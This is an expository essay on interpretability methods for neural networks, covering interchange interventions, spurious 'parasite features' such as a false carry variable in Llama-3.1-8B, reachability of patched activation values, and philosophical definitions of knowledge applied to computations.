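Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if we divide a set of activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up approximately to the effect of copying the whole set. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts would move the output in the opposite direction. For example, suppose the source is 1 higher than the base in the first of two activations and the same in the second, and the output equals the second activation. Copying both activations changes nothing in the output. Copying along the diagonal between them adds ½ to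 each and raises the output by ½, while copying along the other diagonal lowers it by ½.

Tanyel and Ayvaz used distributed alignment search to learn single directions at many places in six small language models, across 78 tasks. At 16,489 of the 18,221 places they compared, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying all the activations there. At 4,300 places, the direction had an effect even though copying all the activations had no significant positive effect, but half of these effects were less than 4% as large as the effect of changing the whole input. Much of the excess effect comes from the training objective, which usually rewards larger effects without limit. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of copying all the activations, most of the excess disappeared.

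They recommend reporting the effect of copying everything alongside that of any learned direction. This is an easy and useful check on the size of an effect, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents the right variable. In GPT-2's residual stream, the faithful direction also had a larger effect than copying everything (140.7% versus 123.6%). In the three-activation network, the halfway direction had exactly the same effect as copying everything, so the check would not have flagged it.

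### Gender that controls the verb

*Parasite Features* describes a broader class of false findings that don't depend on an idle part. It begins with a thought experiment about an English language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. We add one neuron whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. No other part of the model uses this neuron's value, so the model behaves as before.

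Suppose we test the false hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A second coordinate controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". "The man next to the counter" might have the coordinates (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" (1, −0.5), so the model continues both with "is". If we copy from the second sentence into the first along the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes, we add 1 to each of the first sentence's coordinates. The result is (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are", which makes the subject's gender seem to control the verb.

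The paper calls the gender coordinate a discriminative direction, meaning that a gap along it separates two groups of inputs. It calls the verb coordinate a steering direction, meaning that a large enough push along it, one way or the other, determines the output. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction and a steering direction that the model itself does not connect. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is a special case in which the discriminative direction has no effect and the steering direction is normally unused. In general, the model may use both directions for other purposes, such as using gender to choose between "he" and "she".

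This definition also avoids much of Wu and colleagues' objection, because the fault is now that the map makes a connection missing from the model, not that it uses an idle part. However, the paper doesn't formally define when two directions are unconnected and gives only two signs that they are. The directions may concern unrelated features of the data, such as gender and verb number in English, or moving along one may not change the effect of the other.

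### When linear maps can join two directions

The paper proves that linear maps can always create a parasite feature if the groups of inputs are sufficiently compact and far apart. Swapping one coordinate of a linear map turns the base's activations h_b into

h = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

Here h_s is the source's activations, r is the direction along which the swap measures the difference between the runs, and w is the direction in which it changes the base. The map can use almost any r and w, as long as r · w = 1. For the idle carry flag, r was the flag alone, and w changed the flag by 1 and the answer by 10.

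To build a parasite feature, take r as the discriminative direction and let w include k units of the steering direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, k has to meet two requirements:

- A source from the other group must change the output. The groups are at least 2d apart along r, so the swap moves the base by at least 2dk. This must exceed m + t, where t is the threshold for steering the output and m is the furthest that any ordinary input lies along the steering direction.
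- A source from the same group must leave the output alone. Members of a group are at most s apart, so the swap moves the base by at most sk. This must be less than g, the smallest distance from an ordinary input to the threshold.

A suitable k exists whenever (m + t)/2d is less than g/s. The same condition applies to directions that are not perpendicular, as long as they are not parallel. The proof also relies on the network giving the algorithm's answers without intervention, because a swap within a group does not change the output.

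A rotation cannot amplify the change in this way, because r and w must be the same unit vector. The paper's theorem for rotations therefore requires d itself to exceed m + t, and it also limits how much each group can vary. These conditions are harder to meet, but a network could still meet them.

The idle carry flag shows why distance matters. It was useless to a rotation when stored as 0 or 1, but suppose the network stored it as 0 or 1,000 and still never used it. We can then tilt the flag's direction towards the stored answer by a little over half a degree (a sine of 0.01). Copying from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 along this direction lowers the stored answer from 91 to 80.994, which the network prints as 81 if it rounds before printing. The stored answer ends up within 0.02 of the prediction for every pair of two-digit problems, so with rounding, a rotation would give this network a perfect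 score for a carry it never uses.

### False connections in real models

In practice, the researchers looked for parasite features using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates all the activations, then applies another linear map to just two of the new coordinates. The swap replaces one of these two coordinates.

The researchers first tried to make gender control verb number in pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion weights. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. It had a strong effect in many layers, usually larger than that of a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map multiplied the odds of the target verb by about 17 at best, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, however, a plain rotation did just as well, multiplying the odds by about 13. The researchers don't say why, but they mention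 the possibility that rotations alone find parasite features in that model.

They also trained a map on Llama-3.1-8B to make the topic of a review control its sentiment. Copying from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into the same sentence about a concert should make the model more likely to call the concert review negative, although both reviews are positive. On new sentences, swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the target word by about 37.

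These two results would mislead few people, because the models' ordinary behaviour already contradicts both hypotheses. A competent model writes "is" after "the woman" and calls a glowing review of breakfast positive. Column addition is harder to rule out from behaviour, because it gives the right answer to every ordinary sum and Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of them correctly.

### A carry that the model does not add with

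Searches using rotations had not found a carry in Llama-3.1-8B, but a search using the slightly more flexible map did. The researchers trained the map on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 others, getting the best results in layer 20. Swaps such as the one from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 generally changed the answer as column addition predicts.

They then examined the plane formed by the two coordinates that the map had adjusted. They chose points across this plane, moved a randomly chosen sum to each one and recorded how the sum's answer changed. Ordinary sums form two clusters, one with a carry and one without, separated along one diagonal of the plane. Answers change by 10 only when a sum moves far enough along the other diagonal. Both clusters lie in the region where answers stay the same.

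If the model used this variable to add, moving 27 + 64 into the no-carry cluster should give 81, but according to the researchers' picture of the plane, the answer should stay at 91. To get 81, the swap has to replace one coordinate and keep the other, which puts the sum outside both clusters. Similarly, in the thought experiment about gender, copying both coordinates from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, −0.5), and the model still writes "is".

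For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on a connection that pythia-1b should make, between the grammatical number of the subject and that of the verb. The clusters for singular and plural subjects lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs, respectively. The discriminative and steering directions were no longer perpendicular and could be aligned with each other. The perpendicular directions in the addition task are therefore not just a product of the map or of how the researchers drew the plane.

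Next, they removed the plane from the model's activations to see whether it could still add. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. In ten trials that removed random planes instead, accuracy was 99.12% ± 0.13. The plane they had found may therefore matter very slightly more than a random one. Nearly half of all sums have a carry, so a model that had lost the only representation of the carry it used should get many more answers wrong.

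The researchers acknowledge that this test is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. Llama might have a second copy of the carry that takes over when the first is removed. That copy would have to preserve the answer when the plane is missing but not when the swap overwrites one coordinate. This is possible, since the swap pushes the activations in a direction that changes the answer. The picture of the plane gives a simpler explanation, which is that the model did not use this variable for carrying.

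To me, the most persuasive evidence comes from training the same kind of map to find something absurd. The researchers kept the distinction between sums with and without a carry, but trained the map to change the answer by 7, or by any other whole number from 1 to 9, instead of 10. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. With a change of 7, removing the "carry" from 27 + 64 gives 84, though no method of adding in columns has a carry worth 7. Passing the interchange test is therefore very little evidence that the carry worth 10 is real, although this result does not prove that it is false.

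The carry needs this extra evidence because it lacks one of the paper's two signs of a parasite feature, a connection between things that should be unrelated. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English, so a connection between them is suspicious from the start, but a carry is supposed to change the answer by 10, so its connection to the answer is expected.

So when the answer changes to 81, the intervention has produced the result that column addition predicts without changing a variable that the model seems to add with. The activations record that 18 + 11 has no carry, and the later layers allow the intervention to lower the answer by 10. The map supplies the step from the missing carry to the lower answer. A learner who adds by column has to take that step, and researchers wanted to find it in the model.

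The researchers note that Llama may still store a carry in a non-linear form. If it does, a search limited to linear maps would miss the real carry and could still return the false one. They recommend continuing to use more flexible maps on difficult tasks, with careful checks for parasite features.

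## Which values may be written into a network

To make Llama-3.1-8B answer 81 to 27 + 64, researchers had to change its activations to values that ordinary sums do not produce. This is possible because a memory location accepts any number. But a network's response to a state it never enters on its own may be poor evidence of how it works. A variable's value is reachable if the variable takes that value on at least one permitted input without intervention. Whether researchers should insert only reachable values depends on what they want to find out.

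### Five things to insert

| Inserted value | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if this component contributes nothing? |
| The average over many runs | What depends on how this component varies from input to input? |
| Random noise | What still works when this component is unreliable? |
| The value from another run | What depends on the difference between these two inputs? |
| The value from an already altered run | What effect does a change have along one particular route? |

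*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value in a network. It isn't neutral in the hand-built network for the two-pairs task, where units h3 and h4 are both 0 when the second pair matches. Setting them to zero therefore has the same effect on the rest of the network as a matching second pair.

Averages are no more neutral than zeros. If the inputs are 0 or 1 and all four second pairs are equally likely, h3 and h4 average 0.25 each, so q = 0.5. When the first pair matches, the output is 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005, or "no". When the first pair differs, the output is 0, or "yes". The network gives these same answers when the second pair differs, so using averages to delete the comparison inserts "different", whereas using zeros inserts "same".

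*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Replacing the output with zero removes both, while replacing it with the average removes only the variation. A component that supplies the same large constant on every input would therefore look essential when replaced with zero and unnecessary when replaced with its average. Using zero also avoids a second run, and *reward-lens* (2026) suggests it when researchers have no contrasting pair of inputs.

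Noise usually means random numbers with the same average and spread as the activations they replace. If researchers draw each number separately, they ignore correlations between the activations. In the two-pairs network, such draws would often be negative, but a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

An interchange intervention inserts a value from another run of the network. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares the effect of this swap with that of deletion to separate the content a component carries from its mere presence. The choice of inserted value does not always matter. In GPT-2 Small, the same early block of neurons came out as the most important for recalling facts whether activations were replaced with zeros, averages or values from another run.

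The last kind of value helps when one activation affects the output in several ways. In the adding network that stores the sum of the units digits, replacing the 11 in 27 + 64 with the 9 from 18 + 11 changes both the carry and the written digit, so the answer is 89. To isolate the carry, we record the leading digit from this altered run, which is 8. We then run 27 + 64 again with the stored sum left at 11 and overwrite only the leading digit with that 8, which gives 81. Taking the leading digit directly from 18 + 11 would have inserted a 2 and given 21. Geiger and colleagues call this method a recursive interchange intervention, and practitioners call it path patching. Its drawback is that the inserted value comes from a run that may have been in an unreachable state.

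### When the choice changes the conclusion

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models process rare and common words differently. They gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model reads something like "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. For each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, they searched for a small circuit that could do most of the task alone. Some connections appeared in the circuits for only one band.

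If those connections have a function specific to that band, adding them to the connections shared by all the circuits should help most with words from that band. It did when the researchers filled the remaining connections with activations from a corrupted prompt. The advantage was only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points but was statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). With zeros, the gap was at most 1.2 points and was reversed in two models. With averages, the gap was not significant in any model (p ≥ 0.093).

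Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from the replacement method. The result with zeros is weak evidence on its own, because zeros reduced the larger models' performance almost to chance, which left little room for a difference. The circuits still worked with averages, at accuracies between 14% and 68%. A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no specialisation, but an effect that appears with only one of three replacements is a poor basis for a claim about the network.

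Other results vary far more with the choice of values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for a code-documentation task that work when the rest of the model receives activations from a corrupted prompt. When the rest of the model received average activations instead, the circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model still scored 0.92.

This sensitivity sometimes indicates a weak test. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks in GPT-2 Small for backup components, which take over when others fail. Removing components one at a time and replacing their values with zeros ranked the backups above other components with a score of 0.603, where guessing would score 0.5. Using averages instead raised the score to 0.753. A method that accounts for other removals scored between 0.941 and 0.974, whether the replacements were zeros, averages, noise or values from other runs.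 Removing a backup while the main component still works has little effect, so the first test had little to measure.

### A value that no input produces

In the two-pairs network, suppose the first pair matches, so that p = 0, and we set the second pair's units h3 and h4 to (5, 5). Then q = 10, and the output is

y = ReLU(0 + 10 − 0.99 × 0 − 0.99 × 10) = 10 − 9.9 = 0.1

This means "no". But the two units are equal, and under the rule that equal units mean "same", the algorithm has two matching pairs and predicts "yes". The setting (0, 0) also has equal units, and its output is 0, which means "yes", as predicted. The difference is that matching pairs produce (0, 0), while no input makes both units positive.

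The algorithm may not be at fault. If the first pair differs, so that p = 1, then (5, 5) gives ReLU(9 − 0.99 − 9.9) = 0, which means "yes". The network treats (5, 5) like any mismatched second pair. If we had said that a positive sum means "different", the algorithm would have been right both times. The two rules agree on every reachable value, so ordinary runs give no reason to prefer either one.

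Geiger and colleagues avoid the choice by leaving the translation undefined for every value that no input produces. Their larger version of this network compares three shapes, so it has 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for each comparison. The claim that the algorithm describes the network covers only those swaps, not (5, 5). *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) therefore classifies interchange interventions as weaker than interventions that may set any value.

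### Reachable parts in unreachable combinations

Any value copied from a source run is reachable, because the network computed it in that run. But the rest of the altered run comes from the base, and the combination may be unreachable. Suppose the second pair is (0, 5) in the base and (5, 0) in the source, and h3 and h4 take the same values as the pair in each run. If we copy only h3 from the source, h3 and h4 become (5, 5), which is unreachable even though each can be 5 separately.

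Copying h3 and h4 together avoids this. The two pairs of inputs can vary independently, so every value of {h1, h2} occurs with every value of {h3, h4}. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that exchanging coordinates between runs always gives a reachable result if and only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of the others. This condition fails if the possible activations form a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle.

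An unreachable combination of activations can produce the output that a hypothesis predicts. In another example by Grant and colleagues, the sign of h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4 determines the answer, and h1 equals h2 on every input. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h2 from the source into the base produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which no input can produce and which also gives −1. This makes the answer seem to depend on h2, but in ordinary runs h1 and h2 cancel, and h3 and h4 determine the answer. Grant and colleagues think such an exact balance is unlikely in real networks.

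The carry is a less artificial example of the same problem. Suppose a layer stores the digits 7 and 4 along with the carry, because later layers need them to write the units digit. If the network always computes the carry correctly, every ordinary run with these digits has a carry of 1. Setting the carry to 0 then creates a combination that no input produces, because 7 + 4 is greater than 9.

So the intervention, which was meant to avoid an impossible supposition, puts the network in a state that no input can produce. That state is physically possible, but a rule that allowed only reachable combinations would forbid the experiment. Whether the response is evidence about ordinary runs depends on the later layers. If they read the carry from one place and the digits from another, each part does what it would do in some ordinary run. If some unit compares the carry with the digits, the intervention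 may activate machinery that is normally inactive.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues checked how far common interventions take activations from their usual range. They studied three methods:

- adding the average difference between two kinds of input;
- rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes them as a few active features;
- distributed alignment search.

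For each method, Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with the ordinary activations they were meant to imitate. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. As a baseline, they measured the distance between sets of ordinary activations. All three methods produced distances above this baseline, though Grant and colleagues note that this does not make the findings obtained with these methods wrong.

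A divergence is harmless to many claims if later computation ignores it. For example, the next weights map a change along the idle part of a direction to zero. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 7 may create a combination of activations that has never occurred before, without affecting anything later. But a change that the next weights map to zero could still mislead somebody studying single weights, because the products of single weights and activations can change even when their total doesn't.

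Their example of a harmful divergence is a small circuit in which a positive score means class A and a score of zero means class B. Three units add to the score. Ordinary class-A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no ordinary input activates the third. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to the activations for a class-B input. For one class-B input, the score rises to 0.5, entirely through the third unit. For the other, it rises to 0.25 through the first unit, as it might for an ordinary class-A input. The answer changes to A both times, but in the first case it changes through a unit that the network never normally uses.

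To confirm that the divergence was responsible, Grant and colleagues move the altered activations to the nearest mixture of ordinary class-A activations, after which the score is no longer positive. But this check does not distinguish the two cases, because it also removes the effect for the second input, where the third unit stayed off. In both cases the nearest mixture is the average of the two class-A activations, which the circuit gives a score of zero. Recording which units are active, which they also recommend, does distinguish the two cases.

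A divergence may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit, the same altered activations give A in one context but a third class, C, in another, where ordinary activations would not give C. Nobody can test every context, so changes of this kind may go unnoticed even when an intervention succeeds.

They reduce the divergence by adding a penalty to the search for directions. For each swap, they find ordinary inputs that have the values the altered run should have, average the activations for those inputs, and penalise the distance between that average and the altered activations. In a language model with seven billion weights, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On simulated data with ten classes, replacing the usual search with one that used a version of the penalty alone reduced the divergence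 from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised accuracy from 0.997 to 0.9988.

The benefit was clearer on unfamiliar classes. When the researchers searched for directions using closely spaced classes and tested them on widely spaced ones, and vice versa, the directions found with the penalty transferred better. Across 30 searches, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the other group.

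This is a good reason to measure divergence, but the transfer results come only from simple simulated data. Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence does not guarantee that hidden routes are inactive, and they have no general method for recognising harmful cases. Parasite features can arise even with reachable values. The penalty also needs ordinary runs as targets. For 27 + 64 without its carry, suitable runs would include 20 + 61, which has the same tens digits and written digit but no carry. None of these runs would contain both the 7 and the 4.

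### Which run to alter

Researchers who swap values between two runs also have to choose which run to change. Noising puts a value from a corrupted run into a clean one, to test whether a component is necessary for the clean answer. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore that answer.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose an adding network stores two copies of the carry and adds 1 to the leading digit if either copy is on. Turning off one copy in 27 + 64 leaves the answer at 91, so neither copy seems necessary. Turning on one copy in 18 + 11 changes the answer from 29 to 39, so each seems sufficient. If the network instead requires both copies to be on, each seems necessary but not sufficient. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains that, in general, noising finds all the inputs to an "and" gate and denoising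 finds all the inputs to an "or" gate, and it recommends using both. A full set of interchange interventions includes both tests, because every input serves as both base and source.

Copying and deleting can also change the output by different amounts. If a component adds β × a to the output, copying it from run A into run B changes the output by β × (a_A − a_B), while deleting it from run B removes β × a_B. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. For example, deleting a component that is 0 in run B does nothing, but copying a value into it can change the answer. This is why *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to calling a component "the" mechanism after a successful patch. The patch shows that changing the component is enough to shift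 the output on average, but changing other components might do the same.

The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* applies four tests to the candidate circuits in a toy network. It treats a circuit as one component and the rest of the network as its environment:

- **Sufficiency:** Put the clean circuit into a corrupted run. The clean answer should return.
- **Necessity:** Put the corrupted circuit into a clean run. The clean answer should disappear.
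- **Completeness:** Put the clean environment into a corrupted run. The clean answer should not return.
- **Independence:** Put the corrupted environment into a clean run. The clean answer should remain.

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but a single circuit scored highest for completeness and independence.

All four tests combine a clean part with a corrupted part, but researchers overwrite the circuit in the first two and the environment in the last two. The part they don't overwrite can still respond. For example, a network might be a chain in which one unit copies the input, a second copies the first, and the output copies the second. If we propose the first unit alone as the circuit, it passes the tests for sufficiency and necessity, because the second unit follows whatever we write into the first. It fails the other two, because overwriting the second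 unit determines the output whatever the first contains. Tests on the environment can therefore expose a circuit that leaves out part of the mechanism.

The comparison covers one toy network and four inputs. It did not settle how the units in the winning circuit are connected, because versions with the same units but different connections all had the same scores.

### What a score averages over

Even when every inserted value comes from another run, a high score applies only to the mixture of swaps that researchers tested. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* makes this explicit by defining fidelity as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. Its first experiment simplifies a 512-unit layer of a handwritten-digit recognition network to 256, 128 or 64 units. To test each simplified network, the researcher runs two images, swaps each retained unit's value between them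 with probability p, and checks whether the original and simplified networks still agree.

The result depends heavily on p. When p was 0.1, one version with 256 units agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to show with 95% confidence that its fidelity was at least 90%. When p was 0.5, the same version agreed only 68.9% of the time, and none of the twelve versions could be shown to reach 90%. The choice of disagreement measure also mattered at p = 0.5, where two measures gave fidelities of 0.674 and 0.578 in the same setting, but it made no detectable difference when p was 0.2 or less.

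With 256 units, a p of 0.1 swaps about 26, and a p of 0.5 swaps about 128. In the second case, half of the retained activations might come from a picture of a 3 and half from a picture of a 7. A low score could mean that the simplified version is wrong about the mechanism, or that these hybrids are so unlike ordinary activations that the two networks respond to them in unrelated ways, and the score does not distinguish between the two. The paper recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions, and warns that a certified score doesn't establish that the simplified version captures the right causal structure.

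### Reachable by which inputs

Whether a value is reachable depends on which inputs are allowed. In the two-pairs network, h3 is never 200 if the inputs are all 0s and 1s, but if any numbers are allowed, the second pair (200, 0) makes it 200. With that second pair and a first pair of (1, 0), p = 1 and q = 200, so the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, or "no". The right answer is "yes", because both pairs are mismatched, so the algorithm no longer describes the network once such inputs are allowed. But (5, 5) stays unreachable whatever numbers we allow, because of the network's weights.

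For a language model, the widest set of inputs from which to take activations is every prompt the model can accept. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at every word position, almost never produces an activation that a prompt could produce. The prompts can be listed one by one, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation will almost surely match none of them. Even a vector chosen to produce a reachable activation at one position will almost surely fail to do so at the next.

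The theorem concerns exact matches, so an activation can count as unreachable even if it differs from a reachable one by only a billionth. This makes exact reachability too strict a test for separating good interventions from bad ones. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work. The test is also too permissive, because the prompts include gibberish whose activations may be nothing like those in normal use.

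For networks whose inputs vary continuously, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires a circuit to keep working for every value that the rest of the network could supply over a range of inputs the researcher chooses. This guarantees much more than testing a sample of values would, but only within the chosen range.

Once researchers choose a set of inputs, the network determines which values are reachable. The purpose of the explanation should guide the choice of inputs. For a network that adds two-digit numbers, the obvious set is all 8,100 possible problems. For a language model, explaining ordinary use requires a narrower set than finding out how the model might fail.

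The state that contains a 7, a 4 and no carry is unreachable only if the network computes the carry correctly on every permitted input. A language model that adds by column might lose the carry when the same sum appears in a long or confusing prompt. That prompt would make the state reachable, and researchers could compare what the model does after its own mistake with what it does after an intervention.

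## What interventions can contribute to a definition of knowledge

If a language model loses the carry in 27 + 64 only when the prompt is confusing, it seems natural to say that it knows that 7 + 4 exceeds 9 in ordinary prompts but not in confusing ones. The sensitivity condition can't support this distinction, because every belief in a necessary truth meets it. Changing the input and overwriting activations are more useful because a network can fail these tests. They suggest a definition. A computation knows whether a property holds of its input if:

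- an internal variable has one value on the permitted inputs with the property and another on those without it (tracking);
- later steps use this variable to compute the answer (use);
- switching the variable to its other value changes the answer to match (control).

The word "knows" here does not imply that the computation has beliefs or understands anything.

A program can answer "Is n prime?" for whole numbers from 2 upwards as follows. It sets a variable called Divisor to 0, divides n by every whole number from 2 to n − 1, and changes Divisor to 1 if any division leaves no remainder. It then answers "yes" if Divisor is 0 and "no" if it is 1. To test tracking, we run the program on many numbers and find that Divisor ends at 0 for the primes and 1 for the rest. To test use and control, we copy the final value of Divisor from the run on 18 into the run on 17, just before the program answers,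 and its answer for 17 changes from "yes" to "no".

18 is composite, and a memory location can hold a 1 while the program is working on 17, so neither test supposes that 17 is composite.

### Programs that pass and programs that fail

Sam's broken calculator, which reports that every number is prime, met the sensitivity condition for 131,071, but it does not meet this definition. Even if some part of its memory tracks whether the number is prime, overwriting that part would not change the answer.

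An adding network that computes a carry flag and then ignores it also fails, as long as "switching the variable" means changing only the flag. If we may redescribe the flag and the stored answer together, the network passes, much as the one-step circuit for the two-pairs task did. Geiger and colleagues hold that the one-step circuit meets all three of Harding's conditions for representation, although sameness is then represented by an operation on the circuit instead of a set of its states. To make the ignored flag fail, we must therefore decide what counts as the variable before looking at the effects of changing it. The new value should also be a value the variable takes in ordinary runs, since the false carry in Llama-3.1-8B changed the answer only when researchers pushed activations outside their usual range.

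A program can also pass because of which inputs we happened to test. Suppose it answers "yes" whenever 2ⁿ − 2 is divisible by n. This is true of every prime and, from 2 to 340, of no other number, so the program is always right in that range. At 341 (11 × 31), it wrongly answers "yes". If we tested only the numbers up to 340, we would find a variable that tracked primality perfectly and controlled the answer.

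The later steps use the variable correctly, but the variable responds to the wrong property. More interventions on those numbers would not have revealed this problem, because only a new input can. When we claim that a program knows something, we therefore have to state which inputs the claim covers. This program meets the definition for numbers up to 340, but if we extend the range to 1,000, it is wrong about 341, 561 and 645, and we have to decide whether three errors in 999 numbers are too many.

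A lookup table meets this definition of knowledge. Suppose a program has a table that lists every number from 2 to 1,000 as "prime" or "not prime". When asked about 17, it copies the entry for 17 into a variable and prints it. That variable tracks primality and controls the answer. It seems fair to call this knowledge, even though the program only looks up the answer, because people who have learned the primes below 100 by heart do know that 97 is prime. The network that memorised its sums is different only because we asked it about the carry. It has an entry for 27 + 64 but no variable for the carry, so it knows the sum but not whether there is a carry.

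The table reveals a weakness in the definition. In any program that answers correctly, the answer is itself a variable just before the program prints it, and this variable meets all three conditions. So for a program to know the thing it reports, the definition requires only that it report correctly on the permitted inputs. Interventions add something only when the property is intermediate, such as the carry, or when we expect the same variable to affect several kinds of answer.

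In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask that a model's representation of a belief affect more than its answers to direct questions about that belief. They imagine telling a language model that one record player costs $50 and a similar one costs $75, and asking which to buy to save money. The model recommends the first because it is cheaper. If we then push its activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity and it recommends the second "because it is cheaper", we have evidence that it was using the comparison to give advice. Changing a table entry that only answers "Is 75 bigger than 50?" would not change the advice.

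It is harder to test whether an activation represents a belief than whether it represents a carry, because what a model does with a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs would help a model that aimed to deceive its users as well as one that aimed to inform them, but the two would give different answers. The algorithm for column addition predicts the effect of changing the carry, but we have no comparable account of everything a language model does with a fact.

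### A map that nobody reads

Excluding the ignored carry flag may be too strict. In the forum series *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) looks for a definition of knowledge that an observer could apply to any physical system without first deciding which parts of it are agents or computers. One post, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, considers the idea that knowledge links an agent's performance to the actual state of its surroundings.

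Flint's test is to "kidnap" the agent. Suppose a go-kart's computer uses a camera to plan each turn. Just as the go-kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world and replace the turn with a left one. The go-kart will take this turn worse than if it had approached a left turn normally, because it has already partly committed to going right. The loss of performance measures how much the agent had learned about its surroundings. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course does equally well with or without the switch. This is true even if it saves all its sensor readings to a disk and so holds a great deal of information about the track.

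For a network, this test and the interchange intervention are the same operation. Suppose an adding network has computed the carry for 27 + 64, and we replace the digits with those of 18 + 11 before it computes the sum. It answers 39 instead of 29. It gives the same answer if we run it on 18 + 11 and copy in the carry from 27 + 64. Flint changes the world and keeps the internal state, while patching an activation changes the internal state and keeps the input. Both combine an internal state from one situation with the facts of another.

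Flint rejects this definition because of a counterexample in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship then sinks with the crew and the map. Nobody acts on the map, so changing the coastline would not affect anyone's performance, yet it seems strange to deny that the map contained knowledge. One comment on the post replies that the same reasoning would apply to the data recorder, since we could retrieve its disk and find accurate readings. Either both the map and the recorder contain knowledge or neither does, unless we consider how much work it takes to turn their contents into a decision.

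Another comment proposes a definition that depends on a possible user. A navigator uses the knowledge in a map if changing the map would change the steering, and if steering by the map brings the ship to its destination from a wider range of starting conditions. Seeing the coastline directly should also help the navigator a lot without the map, but little with it. If a small change, such as moving the sunken map onto another ship, would lead to its use, the map would still contain knowledge that the navigator could use.

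The ignored carry flag is like the sunken map. One added connection with the right weight would let later steps use the flag, and the network could then add by column. However, the digits 7 and 4 are also in the network, and with slightly more machinery we could compute the carry from them. If we allowed any amount of added machinery, a network would count as knowing everything that follows from its inputs. It seems better to say that the flag makes the carry available but the network does not use it, because the definition is meant to explain why the network answers 91, and an unused flag plays no part in that.

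### Judging the method behind an answer

The program that tests whether 2ⁿ − 2 is divisible by n correctly calls 17 prime, and 17 is necessarily prime. But it also wrongly calls 341 prime, which seems to count against its knowing that 17 is prime. Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by asking whether a belief is safe, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. On a common version of this condition, however, a belief is safe if it is true in all nearby possible worlds where the person holds it, so every belief in a necessary truth is automatically safe, just as it is automatically sensitive.

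*Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* describes a mathematician who believes that an ordinary coin is an oracle. She decides that Fermat's Last Theorem is true if and only if the next toss lands heads, and it does. Her belief is true in every world where she holds it, but she doesn't know the theorem. The paper therefore requires, for knowledge, that she could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. Her belief is unsafe because the coin could have landed tails without any change to mathematics, and she would then have believed that the theorem was false.

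The case of Sam and his calculator remains a problem, because the calculator would never have told him that 131,071 was not prime. The paper gives two replies. The more ambitious reply is that Sam's belief also partly answers the question "Which numbers are prime?", and he could easily have answered that question falsely by typing in a composite number. The more modest reply is that safety is necessary for knowledge but was never meant to be sufficient. According to the paper, Nozick also relied tacitly on questions when he dealt with necessary truths.

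Widening the question serves the same purpose as testing a program on many inputs. It also leaves the same choice open, because a single belief can answer many questions and the paper does not specify in general which of them matter.

Other philosophers judge a belief by the method that produced it. In *Global Safety*, Paige multiplies 12 by 13 on a calculator and gets the correct answer, 156, but the calculator displays numbers at random. Duncan Pritchard would say that her belief is unsafe because the same method could easily have given her a false one, such as that the product is 146. The paper adds that the problem also arises for truths that aren't necessary. A colour-blind man believes that a frog is green. Every frog that could easily have been there is green, so his belief is safe under the common definition, although he can't tell green from red.

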